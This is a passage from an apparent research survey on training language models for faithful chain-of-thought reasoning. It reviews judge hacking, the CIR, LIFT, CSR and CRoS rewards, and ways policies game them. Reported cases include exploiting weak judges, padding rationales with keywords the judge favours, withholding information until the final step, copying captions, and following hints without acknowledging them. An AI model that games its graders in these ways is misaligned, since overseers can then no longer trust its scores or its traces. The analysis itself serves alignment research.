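Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models with GRPO on school mathematics problems to measure how far they would exploit the mistakes of a judge that marked each answer without seeing the correct one. When the judge had 3 billion parameters, it accepted a growing share of the smaller model's answers to new problems, from 57 to 91 per cent, while the share that were actually right fell from 33 to 25 per cent.

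Across 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one solution that was right until the last step, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge may not be the only reason accuracy rose so little. Direct rewards for correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 points but didn't clearly improve the smaller model's.

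Wang's judges assessed answers, but judging reasoning can fail in a similar way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote a model's prompt to improve its scores. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, and the optimiser changed the prompt to make every rationale begin with boilerplate containing them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The optimiser changed only the prompt, but reinforcement learning against the same judge could favour the same wording.

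A judged reward can cause problems even if the judge reads every trace correctly. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to answer questions about counting and spatial relations in images. Under outcome reward, its accuracy rose but its traces increasingly disagreed with its answers. When they gave credit for a correct answer only if a Qwen3 model judged that it agreed with the trace, the two stayed consistent.

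Training became unstable when they combined this reward with another change. They had added a caption or the opening of a reasoning trace to 40 per cent of the counting and spatial questions. The added text was right half of the time and wrong the other half, which was meant to teach the model to check such text against the image. Instead, the model began to copy it. In one test, the image showed carrot sticks between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, but the caption said celery sticks. The model trained with both changes answered "celery sticks". A model trained with the added text but without the judge wrote its own description of the image and answered "carrot sticks".

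Zhao and colleagues suggest an explanation. Once the reward required the trace and answer to agree, a model could no longer earn credit for a right answer if its trace pointed to a different answer. Copying a caption was an easy way to make the two agree, and it earned full reward whenever the caption was right. They did not test this explanation, and they also saw large differences between random seeds in their other training runs.

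If this explanation is right, the collapse could have happened without any mistakes by the judge, because a trace and an answer that both read "celery sticks" do agree. A program that compared the two would have created the same incentive, so rewarding consistency risks this collapse with or without an outside model.

Defenders of outside graders can reply that a flaw does no harm unless the policy finds it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) offers some support. In their experiments, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest product of two rates: how often the policy already wrote the offending text and how often the judge accepted it. The policy did not exploit the judge at all unless they had first trained it to write such text. However, they studied crude tricks, such as answering with a single bracket, that models rarely produce on their own. Models often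 write fluent but mistaken working, as in Wang's experiment, and they probably often write plausible rationalisations too.

### Cost, closed models and weak graders

Cost is a practical reason to avoid an outside grader, but few measurements support it. Zhao and colleagues call the cost of their judge "substantially higher" than that of checking answers alone, without giving a figure. The cost can add up over many rollouts. REMUL's listeners generate nine continuations for each rollout, so a group of 16 rollouts would need 144.

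Self-computed rewards also take compute. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the policy to measure how likely an answer is after the original trace and after several altered versions. Each version needs a separate calculation, though scoring an existing answer usually takes less compute than generating a new one. Self-computed rewards plausibly use less compute than an outside grader, but this depends on the methods being compared.

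Yu and colleagues give a different reason for using the frozen copy. They want to keep information from an external model out of the reward. When an outside model grades the policy, it is hard to tell whether the policy has learned to reason better or has absorbed something from the grader. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) provides some evidence for this concern, reporting that policies pick up a judge's systematic errors and that doubts shared by several judges turn into refusals by the trained model. Yu and colleagues still used Gemini-2.5-Flash and a small DeepSeek model to evaluate their results, so they removed outside models only from the reward.

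Closed models raise a separate concern, though it is supported only by argument. If a company changes or withdraws a model that others can use only through its service, nobody else can recompute the reward or repeat the training exactly. Verbalization fine-tuning has this weakness because it relies on Claude models. Researchers can avoid the problem by saving a copy of an open model, and the simulators in Counterfactual Simulation Training and the listeners in REMUL are all open. The concern is therefore a reason to avoid closed graders, not outside graders in general.

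Another argument is that a grader weaker than the policy will fail to notice when the policy exploits it. This would matter most for the strongest models, which have no stronger model to grade them. Wang quotes a claim by Kenton and colleagues that exploitation of judges "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", and tests whether the gap in ability determines how fast exploitation develops.

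In one comparison, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge, and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter judge. After about 26 steps, the first judge was accepting half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected. The second judge took about 90 steps to reach that point, even though it was smaller relative to its policy. Across all 12 pairings, training exploited a judge less deeply if the judge had been better at separating right from wrong answers at the start (rank correlation −0.69).

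This suggests that the judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the policy, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the two effects formally. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems as the policy did, so the experiment provides little evidence about policies that are clearly stronger than their judges. It also measured whether answers were correct, not whether traces were faithful. If the judge's own ability is what matters, letting a weak policy judge itself offers no protection, even though it removes the gap between policy and judge.

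### Can better graders meet these objections?

Training a grader on labelled examples, such as those in *GRACE*, can reduce its errors, but improvements on a small set may not carry over to a larger one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge tuned on 15 examples agreed with human labels on 80 per cent of them, but on only 51.9 per cent of the full set of 54.

Researchers can also combine graders. Mittal and Arike found that their three judges tended to miss different faults in single steps, and estimated that combining them could raise detection above 98 per cent. If one objection is enough to reject a step, the combined false-alarm rate would be at least DeepSeek-V3.1's 29.6 per cent. Requiring a majority would reduce false alarms but let more faults through. Combining graders does not remove the errors they share, and Pan and colleagues report that it works better when the graders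 differ more in their original training.

The most direct reply to the objection about text is to give the grader evidence from the policy, as Ferreira and colleagues did with causal estimates and Hase and Potts did with answers to changed questions. This makes an outside grader more useful, but much of the information about faithfulness then comes from the policy itself, and it may be possible to calculate a reward from that information without the grader.

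### Why faithfulness has no fixed answer key

Labels for whether a trace reflects what produced the answer depend on the policy that wrote the trace, so they may not stay correct as training changes the policy. The correct answer to a mathematics problem stays the same throughout training. Labels for which sentences a document supports can also be reused for any model, because the document doesn't change.

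For example, suppose a prompt mentions that a professor favours B. The policy answers B and writes in its trace that the professor's opinion made no difference. If the policy answers C when the opinion is removed, the trace is misleading. After further training, the policy might answer B with or without the opinion. If it then writes the same trace, the correct label changes from misleading to accurate, even though the question, trace and answer are identical.

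*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, tests faithfulness by changing whatever the reasoning trace presents as decisive and running the model again. The trace is faithful if the model's behaviour on both versions matches what the trace implied. A stored set of labels cannot replace the second run, because the labels become outdated as training changes the model.

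The policy therefore has to help produce the label, whatever does the grading. This makes a self-computed reward attractive, because a program can make some of the comparisons between a trace and the policy's behaviour. But helping to produce the label also lets the policy raise its reward by making its behaviour easier to predict, without improving its traces, as happened on two of Hase and Potts's datasets.

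## Can a model's own answer probabilities show that its reasoning mattered?

The simplest way to test whether a policy's answer depended on its trace is to change part of the trace, keep the question the same, and have a program record the probability the policy now gives its original answer. If the probability barely changes, the policy could have given that answer without the altered part, while a large fall suggests that the answer depended on it. Language models already compute these probabilities when they generate text, so no other model has to read the trace.

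*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains the idea behind the test. A prompt can influence an answer through the reasoning trace or directly. If the influence is direct, the trace may look plausible but have no effect on the answer. Changing the trace while keeping the prompt fixed shows how much the answer depends on the trace.

### Early answering and adding mistakes

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced two tests that later methods build on. In the early answering test, the model answered from a reasoning trace cut off after each sentence in turn. In the adding mistakes test, a second model rewrote one sentence to include an error, and the first model continued reasoning from there. Both tests measured how often the answer changed.

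In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2 per cent. When the second model changed 24 to 20 in the trace, the first model calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent.

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks. The table gives results for five of them. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the answer changed more often.

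| Task | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Effect of reasoning on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

The model's answers depended heavily on its reasoning traces for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. Across the tasks, this dependence was only weakly related to how much reasoning improved accuracy. On the logic questions, for example, the answers often depended on the trace even though reasoning barely improved accuracy. Larger models depended less on their traces for most tasks, perhaps because they could answer more of the questions without working them out in text.

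Lanham and colleagues considered neither test conclusive. A trace may correctly describe how the model reached its answer even if the model wrote it after settling on that answer, and a trace that shapes the answer may still be misleading. Adding mistakes to the trace also fails to distinguish a model that ignores the trace from one that notices the error, corrects it and keeps its answer.

Both tests record only whether the answer changed, as does a newer variant in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that replaces the whole trace with three dots. A graded score suits GRPO better, because several rollouts might all keep their answers after a cut to the trace even though the answer's probability moved much more in some than in others.

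### Causal Importance of Reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned early answering into a graded score called Causal Importance of Reasoning, or CIR:

CIR = average of JS(p_k, p_T) over k = 1, 2, …, T

Here T is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the trace. The policy gives its own answer probability p_k after reading the question and the first k tokens, and probability p_T after reading the whole trace. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In this case each distribution has only two outcomes, the policy's answer and anything else, so the formula is:

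JS(p, q) = H((p + q) ÷ 2) − (H(p) + H(q)) ÷ 2

The uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability p is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The divergence is 0 if the two probabilities are equal and 1 bit if one is 0 and the other is 1.

In an invented example, a program checks the probability at four points in a trace.

| Share of the trace kept | Probability of the answer | Divergence from the final probability (bits) |
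|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.2 | 0.397 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.147 |
| 75% | 0.8 | 0.014 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 0 |

The average is about 0.14 bits. If the probability had been 0.9 at every point, the score would have been 0. (Yu and colleagues do not state which logarithm they use, so their scores may be on a different scale.)

A score like this could distinguish between two rollouts that receive the same outcome reward. In the earlier professor example, the rollout that took B from the cue would probably have a low CIR, because B would have been the policy's most likely answer before the derivation began.

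However, CIR measures when the answer became likely, but not what made it likely. If the probability stayed at 0.2 for the first three checks and then jumped to 0.9, the score would be 0.30, more than twice that of the gradual trace. Padding followed by a sentence that names the answer could produce this pattern. CIR also gives a low score to a policy whose answer is likely from the start, even if its output discloses this.

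Yu and colleagues pair CIR with Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), which measures whether the trace alone determines an answer. A program first deletes any explicit statement of the answer from the trace. An outside verifier, gpt-4o-mini, then follows the trace twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the verifier gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

SR is closer to legibility than to faithfulness, and a separate verifier is useful for measuring legibility. The measure is lenient, because a trace can score 1 with important steps missing. As written, the formula also doesn't check whether the verifier's answer matches the policy's. Replacing the verifier with gpt-4.1-mini produced almost the same scores (correlation 0.97), although both verifiers come from OpenAI.

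### What outcome reward does to both scores

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small chat model, with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can grade. The tasks included rotating a grid of numbers, solving small sudokus and counting the ones in a binary number. In each run, they trained the model on 20,000 examples of one task and rewarded only its answer.

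CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR was below 0.1 at the end of training on 18 tasks. Tasks that started with higher scores tended to finish higher, with rank correlations of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. This fits how GRPO works, since it relies on what the policy already samples.

Some traces became almost empty. On a number puzzle called futoshiki, a small Llama model's trace shrank to "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt. Switching to a variant of GRPO called DrGRPO did not make the traces more informative on the five tasks Yu and colleagues tried.

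To test whether the reasoning was necessary, Yu and colleagues trained separate models to answer without any. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the models that reasoned were on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than those that answered directly. On tasks where either score was high, the models that reasoned were 18 points more accurate. This is good evidence that the scores capture something real, because accuracy is measured without using either score. It doesn't show how well CIR would work alone, because Yu and colleagues grouped the tasks by both scores.

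Outcome reward reliably raised both CIR and SR only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Across all tasks, gains in accuracy correlated with gains in SR (rank correlation 0.57), but the correlation with CIR was only 0.17 and could easily be due to chance. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, accuracy rose from 11 to 56 per cent, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Training on answers alone may therefore strengthen reasoning when the model cannot succeed without it.

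Better scores do not guarantee correct reasoning. One sample from the end of the MATH run concerns the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. In the trace, the region is instead a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), which also has an area of 4.5. Outcome reward gives this answer full credit, and CIR cannot detect that the derivation is wrong.

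### Expert traces and added rewards

Yu and colleagues then tried to raise CIR and SR on eight tasks where both had ended close to zero. They first fine-tuned the policy on the reasoning, but not the final answers, from a few traces written by OpenAI's o3-mini. They then trained it as usual with outcome reward. The table gives approximate scores at the end of training.

| Expert traces used | CIR | SR |
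|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30 per cent without expert traces and reached roughly 50 to 63 per cent with the larger sets. Even a handful of examples could help because they gave GRPO better reasoning to reinforce. Like verbalization fine-tuning, this approach uses an outside model before reinforcement learning but not during it.

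The second remedy needs no expert traces. It adds one of the two scores to the reward:

reward = outcome reward + weight × CIR (or SR)

A weight of 1 worked best. For CIR, Yu and colleagues cut each trace at ten evenly spaced points instead of after every token, which reduces computation. The CIR reward uses only the policy's own probabilities, whereas the SR reward requires gpt-4o-mini throughout training.

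Adding either score to the reward generally raised both scores, and accuracy stayed close to the level reached with outcome reward alone. The CIR reward's effect on SR matters most here because a reward computed without a reader made traces easier for a separate reader to use. Three further runs with the CIR reward also ended at similar accuracy, although the model trained only on answers improved faster at first. Yu and colleagues did not repeat the SR runs because of the high cost of calling gpt-4o-mini as an outside grader.

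A policy might also raise SR by repeating the question in its trace. The gains remained under a stricter version of SR that first removed any paraphrase of the question.

The added rewards produced traces with more concrete steps, but some were wrong. In one trace, a CIR-trained model counted the ones in the binary form of 102202527 and got 16. The correct count is 17, and the binary number written in the trace contains only eight ones, so the 16 did not come from the working shown. The policy may still have depended on the trace in the sense that CIR measures, because the trace contained the number 16. Stronger pressure may cause other problems. *CRoS* describes experiments by a different group in which CIR training shortened traces to an average of 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 under outcome reward.

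### LIFT: replacing a step with an irrelevant fact

Answer probabilities can also guide supervised training. An early example, *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024), trained a small model with altered reasoning to make the trace affect the answer more. *LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more automatic method, which other papers cite by its earlier name, FRIT.

LIFT alters one step of a trace at a time. It draws replacements from a library of about 350,000 statements, made up of facts such as "Tokyo is the capital of Japan" and simple sums. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of text as numbers, has sorted these into groups. A program finds the group closest to the original step and picks the least similar statement in it. The policy rewrites that statement in the style of the original step and then continues the reasoning from there. The score is:

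score = log p(original answer | question, original trace) − log p(original answer | question, altered trace)

The logarithms are natural, so a score of 3 means that the alteration made the original answer about 20 times less likely.

LIFT then fine-tunes the policy on altered traces with scores between 0.5 and 8, giving higher-scoring traces more weight. It trains only on the text after the replaced step, so the policy does not learn to write irrelevant facts. Swaroop and colleagues discard traces that score below 0.5 because the policy has usually ignored the replacement or corrected itself, and traces that score above 8 because the text is usually incoherent. The lower cutoff removes most examples of successful self-correction from the training data.

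To preserve accuracy, LIFT adds the correct answer to the end of the higher-weighted examples. This can work against its purpose, because if the irrelevant fact has led the reasoning to a different conclusion, the policy learns to write a correct answer that does not follow from its trace. Without any training on answers, Mistral-7B scored 2.29 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but answered only 24 per cent correctly. With the recommended weight on answers, it scored 1.71 and answered 41 per cent correctly.

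The next table compares LIFT with models fine-tuned only on final answers. StrategyQA contains true-or-false questions that require several facts. The truncation score measures how much the answer's log-probability falls when a step and everything after it are removed.

| Model and test | LIFT score | Truncation score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 1.16 → 1.71 | 3.95 → 5.32 | 50 → 41 |
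| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 0.07 → 0.72 | 0.21 → 0.64 | 77 → 84 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.58 → 1.33 | 3.47 → 4.66 | 90 → 87 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 0.09 → 0.45 | 0.15 → 0.35 | 87 → 91 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.59 → 1.12 | 2.54 → 3.87 | 90 → 90 |
| Qwen3-4B, StrategyQA | 0.03 → 0.58 | 0.15 → 0.48 | 87 → 86 |

The rise in the truncation scores is the more convincing result, because LIFT does not train on shortened traces. But the comparison models had been trained to answer without reasoning, which may have made them depend less on their traces and made LIFT's gains look larger.

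The accuracy figures are less reliable. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change, but Mistral's fall from 50 to 41 per cent on GSM8K is outside their own error margins. They also say they used all 300 test questions from SVAMP, another arithmetic set, but the accuracies they report for it, 0.692 and 0.958, are impossible with 300 questions. All the accuracies from this experiment would fit a test of 120 questions. If the test was that small, the fall on GSM8K and the rise on StrategyQA could both be due to chance.

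A higher score may also not always be an improvement. One question was whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, an energetic kind of dance music, at a funeral. The question included the information that funerals are sombre and rarely involve dancing. Before training, replacing any step of the trace with an irrelevant fact had no effect on the answer, but after training it made the correct answer about 20 times less likely. The model had become more dependent on its trace, but an irrelevant sentence could also mislead it more easily.

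### Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization: changing an operator

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, made the change in probability part of the training loss. Their method, Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization, makes a small edit that breaks the logic of a trace, such as changing a minus sign to a plus. The policy should then give a different answer, or at least become less certain of the original one:

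loss = task loss − λ × KL(answer probabilities after the original trace, answer probabilities after the edited trace)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. Unlike the Jensen-Shannon divergence, it has no upper limit. Because the KL term is subtracted, the loss falls as the two sets of answer probabilities move further apart, and λ sets the term's weight. A λ of 0.5 worked best, while values above 0.7 made the results worse.

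A small editor model is trained with reinforcement learning to make edits that invalidate the trace and strongly affect the policy's answer. A verifier checks that the original trace was valid and the edited one is not, and training skips the extra term if either check fails. The verifier is a set of rules for arithmetic and a natural language inference model for questions that combine facts from several documents. LIFT and this method therefore differ in how they alter a trace and how much they rely on other models.

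| Method | Change to the trace | Use of answer probabilities | Other models involved in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIR reward | Cuts it short | Added to the reward | None |
| LIFT | Replaces a step and regenerates the rest | Select and weight examples | Embedding model that helps choose replacements |
| Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization | Changes an operator or a key term | Part of the loss | Editor, and a verifier model for some tasks |

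Akter and colleagues measure the share of correctly answered questions for which a logical edit changes the answer. For Llama-2-13B on GSM8K, this share rose from 22.4 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning to 85.1 per cent, while accuracy fell from 81.3 to 80.5 per cent. The share was still 61.2 per cent when random operator swaps replaced the learned editor, so most of the reported gain did not depend on the editor.

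The test closely resembles the training objective, so a large gain is not surprising. Results on unfamiliar edits are more informative. When a comparison sign was changed, the model trained only on arithmetic operators changed 71.4 per cent of its answers, compared with 12.3 per cent for the ordinary model.

The paper's example raises doubts about what these figures mean. Jessie has 20 dollars and spends 8. The original trace ends with "20 − 8 = 12", and the edited trace reads "20 + 8 = 12". The ordinary model still answers 12, while the trained model answers 28. Akter and colleagues take the first answer as evidence that the ordinary model ignored the trace. But the edited trace still gives 12 as the result, so a model that copied its answer from the trace would also answer 12. The trained model recalculated the sum and replaced the written result. If many of the edits leave the old result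 in place, the measure partly rewards recalculation.

Other parts of the paper are inconsistent. It gives the gain on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine several documents, as 60.6 points in one place and 59.5 in another. The shares in a breakdown of failures add up to more than 100 per cent, and the paper doesn't explain whether the categories overlap. An appendix describes two datasets that do not appear in the main results. The code was due to be released only on acceptance. The size of the gains needs independent confirmation, though these problems do not prove that the method fails.

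### Blocking the direct route

All three training methods leave the question visible when the policy answers, so the policy can still answer without relying on its trace. *CASE* (2026) strengthens the link between trace and answer during training, then uses a mask at inference to block the direct route from question to answer. Across four datasets and three models, it improved faithfulness by an average of more than 37 per cent over the strongest alternatives while keeping accuracy competitive.

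Even when a mask makes the answer depend on the trace, the trace can still omit factors that influenced its content. In the loan experiment, for example, a mask would not have stopped nationality from influencing the trace without being mentioned in it.

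## How do models game dependence rewards, and does reordering the steps help?

A dependence reward is higher when altering a model's reasoning trace changes its answer or makes that answer less likely. A policy can increase this reward by relying more on its reasoning, but also by writing traces that break easily when a program alters them. Which bad behaviours it learns depends on how the program alters the traces.

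### Withholding, shortening and leaving errors alone

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) can reward a policy for withholding information until the end of a trace. The table compares the gradual trace from the earlier invented example with a trace that reaches the same correct answer but reveals nothing until its last line.

| Trace | Probability of the answer at 25, 50, 75 and 100% | CIR (bits) | Outcome reward + CIR | Advantage |
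|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.14 | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Withholding | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 1.19 |

The advantages are for a group that also contains two wrong rollouts with a reward of 0. GRPO reinforces the withholding trace more strongly, although a reader learns less from it.

Xiao Yu and colleagues, who developed CRoS, compared several dependence rewards by training Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on two kinds of puzzle. In one, the model answers questions about relationships between siblings, friends and colleagues. In the other, Survo, it fills in the missing numbers in a grid using the row and column sums. Each run added a different reward to the outcome reward. The test also included five kinds of puzzle that the model had not trained on.

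| Added reward | Average trace length (tokens) | Accuracy on trained puzzles (%) | Accuracy on unseen puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1,331 | 2.0 | 37.0 |
| None (outcome reward only) | 1,890 | 34.5 | 41.8 |
| Early answering | 350 | 33.0 | 34.2 |
| CIR | 316 | 32.5 | 34.2 |
| Adding mistakes | 754 | 34.5 | 43.0 |
| CRoS | 1,762 | 34.5 | 46.8 |

The two rewards based on cutting the trace, early answering and CIR, made traces much shorter and less useful. An outside judge rated 31 per cent of the steps as informative after CIR training, compared with 52 per cent after training with outcome reward alone. Only 30 per cent of the CIR-trained model's traces explicitly derived the answer, compared with 74 per cent for CRoS. Xiao Yu and colleagues suggest that a trace with little useful information leaves the model closer to guessing, so its answer changes more readily wherever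 the program cuts the trace.

Adding mistakes instead created an incentive against correcting them. A frozen copy of the policy wrote the mistakes, and the reward was the share of tests in which the final answer changed. If the policy corrects a mistake, its answer stays the same and it gets no reward for that test.

After this training, 12 per cent of traces contained words such as "wait" or "actually", compared with 18 per cent under outcome reward. Counting these words is a crude way to detect self-correction, but exploration also fell. On a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, the share of steps that tried a calculation dropped from 80 to 31 per cent.

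### Why CIR training first looked harmless

Qinan Yu and colleagues, who introduced CIR, found that adding it to the reward left accuracy about the same on the tasks they had trained on. The later comparison is consistent with this, since CIR training reduced accuracy only slightly on the trained puzzles. On unseen puzzles, however, the CIR-trained model did worse than the untrained one.

The earlier experiments also left less room for traces to get shorter. They limited reasoning to 1,024 tokens, whereas Xiao Yu and colleagues allowed 4,096, and outcome reward alone often produced nearly empty traces on the earlier tasks. In the later experiments, rewarding CIR produced the shortest traces of all, even though longer traces had tended to have higher CIR in one of the earlier models (correlation 0.7).

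Whether CIR harms accuracy also depends on the training data. When Xiao Yu and colleagues trained on Survo alone, the CIR-trained model solved 43.4 per cent of unseen puzzles, compared with 39.2 per cent for outcome reward and 45.0 per cent for CRoS. Qinan Yu and colleagues had also trained on one task at a time. Nobody has established which training data make CIR harmful.

Even in the earlier experiments, some CIR-trained traces looked suspicious. One task asked for the minimum number of swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The trace introduced two lists for tracking the calculation, filled them with 39 unexplained three-digit numbers, and gave 557 as the answer. Qinan Yu and colleagues had a language model check traces for concrete steps and explicit calculations, and both became more common after CIR training. A check like this might count the unexplained numbers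 as an improvement.

### How CRoS scores a trace

CRoS stands for Causality Reward on Scrambled CoTs, where CoT is short for chain of thought. It changes the order of the steps but keeps their content, so that a policy cannot profit from information that the alteration removes or from errors that it adds. The method has four stages:

1. A program splits the trace at line breaks and treats each non-empty line as a step. It excludes traces with fewer than four steps.
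2. The program shuffles the steps at random to make two altered traces.
3. A frozen copy of the policy reads the question with each version of the trace and calculates the log-probability of the original answer, averaged over the answer's tokens.
4. The program subtracts the average for the shuffled traces from the value for the original trace.

A random shuffle sometimes leaves the steps almost in order. To avoid this, the program calculates Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of pairs of steps still in their original order minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It looks for shuffles that score 0.3 or less. With four steps, the order 1, 2, 4, 3 keeps five of the six pairs in order and scores 0.67, so the program draws again. The order 2, 4, 1, 3 keeps three pairs in order and scores 0, so it passes.

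The score itself is:

score = log p(answer | question, original trace) − average of log p(answer | question, shuffled trace)

Suppose the answer is a single token with a probability of 0.9 after the original trace, and 0.6 and 0.3 after the two shuffled ones. The natural logarithms are −0.105, −0.511 and −1.204. The shuffled traces average −0.857, so the score is −0.105 + 0.857 = 0.75, which means shuffling made the answer roughly half as likely.

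These scores vary a lot between questions, so CRoS ranks the correct rollouts for each question from the lowest score to the highest and bases the reward on the rank:

bonus = 0.3 × [2 × (rank − 1) ÷ (number of correct rollouts − 1) − 1]

If five of eight rollouts are correct and the one above has the second-highest score, its rank is 4 and its bonus is 0.15. It also receives 1 point for the correct answer and 0.2 for proper formatting, for a total of 1.35. Wrong rollouts get no bonus, and neither does a lone correct rollout.

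The weight of 0.3 keeps the reward for correct answers well above the reward for wrong ones. With correct formatting, the lowest-ranked correct rollout earns 0.9 and a wrong one earns 0.2. At a weight of 1, both would earn 0.2. This may be why average accuracy across five levels of difficulty was lower at a weight of 1 (39.8 per cent) than at 0.3 (41.3 per cent). Using raw scores instead of ranks, at a weight of 1, reduced the average to 34.5 per cent, below the 38.0 per cent from outcome reward alone.

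### How much accuracy improves

On the unseen puzzles, CRoS reached 46.8 per cent, and the next best added reward, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), reached 43.8 per cent. Xiao Yu and colleagues used a frozen copy of the small policy as the verifier instead of gpt-4o-mini, so this comparison probably understates how well SR can do.

The main test had only 100 questions for each of the five puzzles. With 500 questions each, CRoS scored 44.9 per cent and outcome reward alone 43.6, so CRoS's lead shrank from 5 points to 1.3. SR fell to 40.6 per cent. Xiao Yu and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so a lead of this size is hard to distinguish from chance.

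Other experiments also favour CRoS. With the larger Gemma-3-12B, it averaged 53.6 per cent across the five difficulty levels, compared with 50.6 for outcome reward, although it did slightly worse on the hardest puzzles. After training on five kinds of game, it led by only 0.2 points at the default difficulty.

The gap between CRoS and CIR is more convincing. In the main comparison, CIR had a weight of 1 and used raw scores, which could have put it at a disadvantage. When Xiao Yu and colleagues ranked its scores and lowered its weight to 0.3, it still averaged 34.1 per cent across the five levels, well below both CRoS and outcome reward alone.

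The evidence that CRoS improves the reasoning itself is weaker. With one response per question, an outside judge found both a correct answer and correct reasoning in 19.4 per cent of responses for CRoS and 18.8 per cent for outcome reward. But CRoS also gave more correct answers overall. Among correct answers, the share with correct reasoning was about 42 per cent for CRoS and almost exactly the same for outcome reward and the untrained model. CRoS had a larger advantage when the test allowed many attempts at each question.

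### More admissions, but also more influence

Xiao Yu and colleagues also inserted hints that pointed to wrong answers. Each hint was a grading function, a user's opinion, metadata attached to the question, or a message about unauthorised access. When a hint changed an answer from right to wrong, CRoS-trained traces acknowledged the hint 34.0 per cent of the time, compared with 20.2 per cent for the untrained model. Under a stricter test that searched for words naming the hint's source, CRoS scored 26.0 per cent and outcome reward came second with 13.3 per cent.

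One question was about the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips, which is 0.234375, but the metadata gave 0.24609375. The model trained with the adding mistakes reward wrote the correct multiplication but gave the metadata's number as the result, without mentioning the metadata. The CRoS-trained model calculated 0.234375, noted that the metadata had a different number, and then gave the metadata's number as its answer.

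The CRoS-trained model was more open about the hint but still followed it, and it followed hints more often in general. The table combines the acknowledgement rates with a sycophancy score, which appears to measure how often hints changed the answer. The last column multiplies the sycophancy score by the share of cases without an acknowledgement, as in Turpin and colleagues' measure of undetected cue use. The product is only a rough estimate because both figures are averages over four types of hint.

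| Added reward | Sycophancy (%) | Hint acknowledged (%) | Hint followed without acknowledgement (%, estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.6 | 20.2 | 8.5 |
| None (outcome reward only) | 13.9 | 18.8 | 11.3 |
| SR | 10.6 | 13.3 | 9.2 |
| Adding mistakes | 15.9 | 16.1 | 13.3 |
| Early answering | 15.4 | 4.8 | 14.7 |
| CIR | 19.1 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| CRoS | 21.8 | 34.0 | 14.4 |

By this estimate, the CRoS-trained model silently followed hints more often than the untrained model, even though it acknowledged a larger share of the hints it followed. Someone relying on traces to catch hint-driven answers would catch more of them but also miss more.

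CRoS also made the model less likely to decline questions it could not answer. On a set of impossible questions, the refusal rate fell from 11.3 per cent before training to 4.0 per cent, compared with 7.6 per cent after training with outcome reward alone. On AbstentionBench, a broader test of when models should decline, it fell from 70.2 to 64.9 per cent.

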